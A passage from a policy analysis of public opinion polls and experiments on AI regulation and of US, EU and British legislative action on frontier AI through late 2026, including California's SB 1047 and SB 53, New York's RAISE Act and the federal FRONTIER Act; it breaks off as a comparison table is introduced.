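In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, sampling error alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The August poll also came after the first disclosures, so it isn't a proper baseline.

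The largest change is in Navigator's measure of priorities. People seem to have become more likely to pay attention to AI without becoming more likely to support its regulation, which is roughly the rise in salience we would expect in Downs's stage of alarmed discovery. But Navigator's two surveys were nine months apart, and in that time people also argued about data centres, followed an election campaign and heard well-known researchers and executives warn about AI. In September, 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. We can't use the surveys to separate the effect of the hacking from the effects of these other events.

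A third Annenberg survey of the same panel would be a much better test, because it could compare each person's answer with the one they gave before most of the disclosures. Gallup's monthly question would also show whether people have begun to name AI among the country's main problems.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Many people outside the United States also want AI regulation. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG, also reported in Axios's 2023 article, 71% of people across 17 countries thought it was necessary. In a separate survey, 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI.

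KPMG found much larger differences in people's confidence that their government could regulate AI, from 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain to 70% in India and 86% in China. The British figure suggests that American doubts about the government's competence are not just a reaction to one president. The Chinese figure is harder to interpret, because people in an authoritarian state may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they lack confidence in the government. It is therefore weak evidence that China's leaders have nearly twice as much public consent for their AI policy as American leaders do.

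KPMG's 71% figure combines responses from 17 countries, several of them in the European Union. The study also came out before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so it can't test the thermostatic model's prediction that Europeans would want less additional regulation once they had a law.

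## Experiments on citizens and legislators

Support for AI regulation seems to withstand at least a mild counterargument. Most American voters still wanted stricter rules when a pollster raised the possibility that such rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. But everyone in that poll got the same warning, so an experiment is needed to measure how many people it dissuaded.

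In one experiment, researchers tested which kinds of AI regulation people in seven countries prefer. In another, they tested which emails about AI policy lead US state legislators' offices to click on a link. Neither experiment presented participants with the cost of a particular law.

### How random assignment works

Suppose a pollster asks 2,000 people whether the government should test new AI models before their release. Half of them, picked at random by a computer, first read a warning that testing would delay products and raise prices. If support is 75% among those who didn't read the warning and 60% among those who did, the warning lowered support by 15 points, give or take four for sampling error. Because the selection was random, the two groups should be alike in age, party and anything else that might affect their answers.

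Comparing two ordinary polls is much less reliable because their questions may differ in several ways at once, as Harris's did when he asked about the Moon programme with and without mentioning its cost.

Random sampling determines who takes part in a study, while random assignment determines what each participant sees. An experiment on volunteers can accurately measure how a message affects them, but its effect on the country as a whole may be different. A poll that asks everyone the same question can't measure the effect of a message, even if its sample is perfectly representative.

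### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary options whose features the researchers vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

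The proposals differed in up to three ways. Each aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. People chose the proposal they preferred and rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

The table shows how much, in percentage points, each feature raised or lowered the chance that people would choose a proposal. Brackets mark results too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

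| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | –2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.5 | –4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (–3.0) | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

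These figures understate the preferences in a direct contest, because in about three pairs out of seven both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't influence the choice. Where the purposes differed, the overall effect of 12.5 points implies that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The figure was about 69% in Britain, 65% in the United States and 51% in China. When people had to choose between government and technology firms, they chose government only about 52 or 53% of the time.

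Safety was therefore the only feature with a large effect, but its effect was weak in China and India. In both countries it is statistically significant only without the weights that correct for under-represented groups. The weights for India are themselves a problem, because the survey reached few people with little education and some of them count as much as 17 times the average respondent.

The type of AI mattered less than the country. Proposals for safety gained 12 points for AI in the workplace and in policing, and 14 points for AI in warfare. People had no clear preference between government and firms for rules about the workplace, but they leaned towards government for policing and warfare. The advantage of international rules was largest in warfare, at 5 points. This is modestly encouraging for a treaty on military AI, although Americans had no clear preference for international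 rules in warfare and the Chinese strongly preferred national ones.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the policies of several major powers do not match what citizens want. They describe American policy as favouring innovation, private authority and national rules. Their estimates imply that Americans would choose a proposal with these features about 40% of the time, against 60% for one that combined safety, government authority and international rules.

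This mismatch seems less politically risky when judged by respondents' ratings than by their choices. Across the seven countries, the estimated average rating ranged from about 4.5 for the least popular combination to 4.8 for the most popular, on a scale where 4 is neutral. On average, then, people mildly supported every kind of regulation on offer. A government that picks a less popular kind may disappoint many voters without angering them, a response close to acquiescence.

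The proposals in the experiment also didn't mention any expense, delay or effect on jobs, so participants could choose safety without accepting a stated drawback. Before each set of choices, everyone read a short paragraph about the benefits and dangers of AI in that field. Because everyone read it, the results can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. A more demanding experiment would attach a randomly chosen drawback to each proposal, such as a six-month delay for new products, and find how large the drawback must be before the safety advantage disappears.

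The respondents came from online panels, and only 61% passed an attention check. Preferences were a little stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably made the overall preferences look slightly weaker than they were.

### Risk messages and the people who worry most

People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. So did those who thought its consequences unpredictable and those who expected it to affect them badly. Political ideology made little difference. These results do not show that warning the public about AI would increase demand for safety rules, because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Worried people may differ from others in many ways, including how much they trust companies.

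To test a risk message, researchers would show a warning about AI to a random subset of participants and then ask all participants the same questions. They would also need to repeat the questions some weeks later, because a campaign would have little use for an effect that ends with the survey. Another group could read the warning together with a company's reply, to measure how well the message works when it is answered, as political messages usually are.

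Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but its preference for government authority over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If affluent people have more influence on policy, as Gilens and Page argued, this might make regulation somewhat less focused on safety without making it more favourable to self-regulation by companies. The comparison needs repeating because the researchers had not planned it in advance and it leaves out everyone with only one or two of these advantages.

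### Briefings and arguments for and against

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses in-depth surveys to find out what people think of a policy once they know something about it. Respondents receive a briefing on the subject, then consider arguments for and against a proposal before giving their own recommendation. This process is closer to a real political debate than an ordinary poll is, and it reduces the problem of many people answering questions they have never thought about.

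The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports strong support for a federal AI agency, compulsory tests and a treaty. The national survey covered 2,509 adults in February 2026. The last column gives the range of overall support across 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, where the Program surveyed 19,564 people in May and June.

| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Competitive states and districts |
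|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation | 80% | 85% | 79% | 75–83% |
| A government test for new AI programs that make critical decisions | 78% | 82% | 78% | 71–85% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 74% | 77% | 73% | 58–77% |
| An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | 82% | 78% | 70–84% |

*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports that respondents were given briefings and arguments in earlier national surveys, not in the one that produced these percentages. The Program chose its 2026 questions because the proposals had won support from both parties in those surveys. The new figures therefore show that the proposals are still popular, but the evidence that they can withstand counterarguments comes from the earlier surveys.

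This way of choosing questions also makes the country look more united than it is. Proposals that divided the parties in the earlier surveys were unlikely to appear in 2026. The series can show that Democrats and Republicans agree on an AI agency, but not how often they agree on AI policy in general.

Some of the 80% support in the Program's survey may come from people who would otherwise have been undecided. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 56% of respondents supported a federal agency, but they made up 80% of those who took a side. If the Program's questions encouraged more people to take a side, opinion may have moved less since 2023 than the rise from 56% to 80% suggests.

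The proposed tests also cover only programs that help to decide such things as insurance claims, loans and hiring, and would check for bias, data protection and compliance with regulations. A frontier developer's new model might need testing for different dangers, such as the ability to hack into computers. Someone who wants an insurer's software tested would probably want that too, but the survey had no question about it. The treaty question is more relevant to frontier AI because it concerns "large-scale AI programs", but it does not specify what the treaty would require of them.

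None of these surveys randomly assigned the information, as far as the Program's published descriptions show. All used volunteers from online panels and weighted the responses to match the population. The Program could turn its method into an experiment by briefing a random half of the sample and asking the other half the same question without a briefing. It could also randomly assign some people to read only the arguments against, which would show how much support those arguments remove when supporters don't get to reply.

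### Regulation and the lead over China

One of the most common objections in Washington to strict AI rules is that they would help China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research put this argument to 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Most preferred stricter regulation even though it might mean giving up the American lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

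This agrees with the result of the forced-choice question in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. People made this choice even though they cared about competition with China. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, most wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China's development of it, yet most of them preferred stricter rules at home to more competitive American companies.

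Republican support may have weakened between the two surveys. In 2025 a majority of Republicans chose stricter rules, while for 2026 Swartz reports only that supporters outnumbered opponents. But the trade-off in the question had changed from making companies "less competitive globally" to possibly losing the lead to China, which may sound more serious. Because the questions differed, we can't tell whether Republicans changed their minds or reacted to a bigger threat.

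Change Research did not randomly assign the warning about China, so the April result can't show how much the warning reduced support. The warning was also mild. It said only that regulation might cause the United States to lose its lead, and a voter who didn't believe this could choose regulation without accepting any loss. An opponent's advertisement would probably say that regulation *will* hand victory to China, and describe the jobs or military strength that Americans would lose. The poll is good evidence that mentioning China does not turn most voters against regulation, but weak evidence about how they would react to months of such advertising.

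### Emails to state legislators

Experiments on legislators are harder to run because legislators are few and busy. The American states offer a way round this, since together they have more than 7,000 legislators. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, inviting each legislator to an online seminar on AI policy that December.

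*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes six versions of the email, which the researchers sent out at random. Some told a story, some offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and some, the control, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Each type came in two forms, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics and social effects. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

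Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, registrations for the seminar and attendance. Compared with the control emails, emails with expert information increased engagement by 28% and emails with stories increased it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories worked better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

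The percentages are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control emails. If each type of email went to about 2,430 offices and 2% of the control group responded, that would be about 49 offices, compared with 62 for expert information and 65 for stories. If 10% of the control group responded, the numbers would be about 243, 311 and 326, and most offices would still not have responded.

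The link in the control emails was also less inviting, because it led to an organisation's home page rather than to a fact sheet or a news story. Some of the increase in clicks may therefore reflect curiosity about the link rather than persuasion, and the person who clicked may have been a member of staff.

Still, in the experiment a story about one wrongly arrested man got at least as much of legislators' attention as facts did. Legislators might be expected to want facts above all on a subject as complicated as AI, and plenty of governments have set up expert groups on that basis. For advocates, the result suggests that a concrete incident can get a legislator to look at a proposal, which is the first step in Kingdon's account of how a problem reaches the agenda.

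Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The researchers could not randomly assign these conditions, so they may not have caused the difference. If better-staffed legislatures respond more because they have people to read the emails, the offices that most need outside help will be the hardest to reach.

### Legislators' own views

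The same researchers followed up the emails with a survey, published in 2026 in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff). Starting in December 2021, they invited 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. Everyone answered the same questions, so the survey was not an experiment.

Among respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Support was lower for particular measures, with 45% backing a law that would require companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Among Democrats, 67% favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry.

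Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties on whether to start regulating, but their survey could easily have missed a real one. It included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of 15 points could be due to chance. The people who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI, since they had replied to an unsolicited email about it.

The survey suggests why legislators can sincerely favour regulation in general but vote against most of the specific laws their colleagues propose. Jacobson and colleagues also studied bills in three states and found that both parties could accept requirements to disclose the use of AI, but some Republicans opposed bills that dealt with racial discrimination or required companies to report more.

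Both the emails and the survey date from about a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many legislators had barely encountered AI. An email about it was probably more novel then, and an offer of basic information more useful. Jacobson and colleagues argue that lobbying has since become more coordinated and that the parties have fewer opportunities to agree. If so, the percentages in favour of regulation in their survey are a poor guide to today's legislatures, though support for a principle likely still differs from support for a particular measure.

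### From answers to votes

Survey answers about AI policy may not predict how people vote. A respondent can choose the safer of two imaginary proposals in a few seconds without giving anything up, while a voter who picks a candidate for her position on AI may also have to accept her position on taxes or abortion. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between invented candidates, randomly varying each candidate's party, position on AI regulation and views on several other subjects. The results would show whether a position on AI could win votes when people also had to weigh party and other issues. Even then, the experiment would draw more attention to AI than most election campaigns do.

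Opening an email or clicking a link in it also doesn't show support for a bill, since a legislator's office that opposes regulation may click to find out what the other side is planning. An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer, on other policy topics, came closer to measuring actual decisions. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he says he worked for a group of legislators in a Southern state for a couple of years. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, randomly assigned four to each of about 75 legislators, and examined how the information affected their positions.

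For each bill, this design compares roughly 19 legislators who heard the briefing with 56 who did not. Every legislator is briefed on some bills and not on others, so the results don't depend on a few who are unusually open to persuasion. Repeating the experiment with AI bills would show whether information changes what legislators do, not just what they click on. Because companies brief legislators too, some participants would need to hear from both sides.

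## What legislatures and executives have done about AI

Legislators have now voted on enough AI measures for us to compare their decisions with the polls. Congress refused to suspend the states' AI laws, but it had passed no rules for frontier developers by the 2026 elections. California and New York passed laws that require these developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, but the laws leave out stronger provisions from earlier bills, such as a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

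In 2026, about two-thirds of Americans thought government had done too little to regulate AI, so a political system highly responsive to public opinion would have done more. But wanting more regulation leaves open which law to pass and which government should pass it, and many of the disputes were about those questions.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Large technology companies wanted Congress to preempt such laws by replacing them with a federal rule. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

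Governors, state attorneys general and campaign groups of the left and right opposed the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had good AI laws, and some objected that the measure put popular internet grants at risk. One opponent, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with the measure's sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of votes, according to Inside Privacy. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

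The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. Blackburn still supported preemption on other terms. In March 2026 she proposed a bill that combined it with protections for children, creators and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the vote partly because it would let senators work on a national framework. Nearly every senator declined to defend a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them.

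That matches what the public seems to want. Annenberg's respondents preferred federal to state regulation of AI, but most also wanted more regulation, and a moratorium on state laws would have meant less.

President Trump tried again that November, without success. He asked Republicans to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, or to pass it separately. Several conservatives in the House objected that preemption would violate federalism, and Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for it, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025).

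On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and made states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The president can direct federal lawyers and attach some conditions to grants, but he can't repeal a state law. The task force began work in January 2026. By May several parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

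Political pressure could work faster than litigation, at least on Republicans. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclosed problems. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia won a Republican primary that June against a sitting state senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things decide a primary, but defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

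### From a federal ceiling towards a federal floor

A federal law can set a ceiling or a floor on how strict state rules can be. Suppose it gives developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident, while one state allows three days and another allows 30. If the federal rule is a ceiling, it replaces both state rules, and every developer has 15 days. If it is a floor, it replaces only the 30-day rule, and the stricter state keeps its three-day limit.

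On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

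Two software trade groups supported the draft, but the AFL-CIO labour federation and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised its limits on the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. In mid-June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that a coalition from Massachusetts, Trahan's own state, asked her to reconsider it. Much of the resistance to the draft, one of the strongest federal proposals yet to regulate developers, therefore came from people who wanted more regulation.

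Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

| Developer | Main duties under the July bill |
|---|---|
| Any company training a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
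| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuous access to records and risk assessments |

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and developers could challenge it in court. This is a considerable power, but the secretary, whom the president appoints, would have to be willing to use it.

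The July bill preempted fewer kinds of state law than the June draft. It barred "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the summary names the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. It is unclear whether the bill kept the three-year limit. The summary gives no end date for the preemption, but Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year freeze in December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

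After the elections, Trahan moved towards making the bill a minimum standard, releasing a new summary on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. Its wording will matter a great deal. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but not require the audits that the federal law does. If courts compare the two laws clause by clause, developers would have to meet both the state's deadline and the federal audit rule, but if courts compare whole laws, somebody must decide which is more protective overall.

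CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. This is a reasonable objection to broad laws that cover every firm using AI to hire or lend, but a weaker one to the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on very large companies. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption of faster AI adoption. A federal floor would still leave companies with different rules in different states, unless it is strict enough that states see little reason to exceed it.

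The change also upset the original bill's bargain, in which developers would accept audits in exchange for one national rulebook. Under a floor, they would face audits without getting the single rulebook. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The new version may be closer to what most voters want but harder to pass while Trump is president.

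### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. They show which rules could survive in a state that has a Democratic government and is home to several of the leading developers:

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
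|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions | The same |
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but the developer must publish a report on each new model |
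| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down before training starts | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Computing providers | Check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | The same |
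| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, for a model trained with $100 million of computing. Those fines were at least ten times what SB 53 allows, but they would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

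Legislators softened SB 1047 before the veto. In August 2024 they dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Several of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would have covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did investors and some California Democrats in Congress.

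The public's view of SB 1047 depended on how pollsters described it. Polls for the AI Policy Institute found large majorities of Californians in favour. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, in which respondents were told that the bill would let state bureaucrats fine small start-ups, found more opposition than support. Most Californians had probably never heard of the bill, so Newsom could not predict from either result how voters would react to a veto.

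Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it took no account of whether a company used a model for something risky. SB 53 does little to meet either objection, because it also selects models by the computing used to train them and developers by their revenue. The two bills differ most in what they require of companies. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener wrote SB 53 largely along those lines, and Anthropic endorsed it. An intermediate version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote.

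Public demand for regulation and persistent legislators seem to have made some law likely, while the companies and the governor had more influence over its content. Lobbying alone does not explain the outcome. The veto left the companies with no law, which most of them would have preferred, but a year later they had to follow published safety plans or face penalties.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

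New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act that December only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

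New York's RAISE Act kept some terms stricter than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase the transparency and accountability of the largest models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks it was probably no coincidence that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft federal bill soon afterwards. By July, Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the state frontier-safety statutes that the bill would displace. Each additional state law gives companies another reason to want a single federal rule, so state laws may have done more than polls to get Congress to address AI.

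Colorado's 2024 AI act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It would have required companies that built or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to assess their systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start to June 2026.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. The AI company xAI and the federal Justice Department had sued over the original act, but Colorado replaced it before any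 court ruled. The lawsuits probably added pressure, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the governor's doubts and the first postponement came earlier.

Industry opposition did not always succeed. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

### Voluntary measures from the White House

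The Trump administration considered a much stronger rule than any of these state laws. In early May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws, officials reportedly discussed requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, publicly compared the idea to the review of new medicines. The order Trump signed about a month later set up only voluntary reviews (Roll Call, 2026).

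On 29 September, after the summer's hacking disclosures, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

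The accord includes a promise of outside auditing, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. Companies may object less to an audit if they help design it and can abandon it without a penalty. For voters who want the government to set safety standards, a signed promise is a poor substitute, but it might still reduce pressure for a law by giving the impression that the government has dealt with the problem.

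### Congress before the elections

The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The bills covered most of the less contentious parts of the Obernolte–Trahan package, such as research. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in another committee. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

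The House moved much faster on electricity prices, a subject that voters had noticed. On 16 September it voted 417–3 for a bill that only directed state regulators to consider making the largest data centres pay the full cost of the upgrades needed to connect them to the grid. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

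### The plans of the new majorities

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills the old Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The incoming majority has many proposals. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and a separate bill would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards and audits before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a new safety agency. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their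 systems down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many more. Wiener, who wrote both of the California bills, will join the House.

Some of these plans are incompatible. A pause would stop the work that audits are meant to make safer, and the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. They haven't settled who should write the bills either. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke after the election about protecting consumers from higher energy costs, an easier cause to unite behind.

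Even a united party could not pass a law alone. By 1 December Democrats had at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate:

| Task | House votes needed | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass most bills | 218 | 60, to end debate | None in the House and 4 in the Senate |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 | 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate |

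Finding four Republican senators looks possible, since some, such as Josh Hawley, have sponsored strict AI bills. Finding enough to override a veto would be far harder, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI. But Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he thinks Trump may be open to persuasion on safety, because Trump is a good politician who "changes his mind every day".

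Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. If they chose the defence budget, Trump would have to accept the rules or veto the whole budget. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Until then, Democrats can compel executives to testify without any Republican votes.

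### Europe and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, which puts it well ahead of the United States in formal law. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, were due in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the EU moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

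Many large European companies had asked for a delay, and officials had not finished the technical standards that firms needed to comply. The delay does not seem to reflect public demand for weaker rules, since Germans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment strongly preferred safety over innovation. It fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because the argument had moved on to dates and standards. But in the same reform the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, harms that voters easily understand and no respectable company wants to defend.

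Britain still has no law aimed at frontier models. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and it then won a very large majority in the House of Commons. The government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

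The British case helps to separate explanations for delay that are hard to tell apart in the United States. A British government with a large majority faces no presidential veto or 60-vote rule, so institutional obstacles can't explain much of the delay. British respondents had the strongest preference for safety of any country in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, but few voters were demanding the bill, so ministers had less reason to hurry. Ministers also wanted AI investment and, according to a 2025 Guardian report, did not want to diverge from the Trump administration.

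### Measures by strength and fate

This table puts the main American measures in rough order, starting with those that would restrict developers most:
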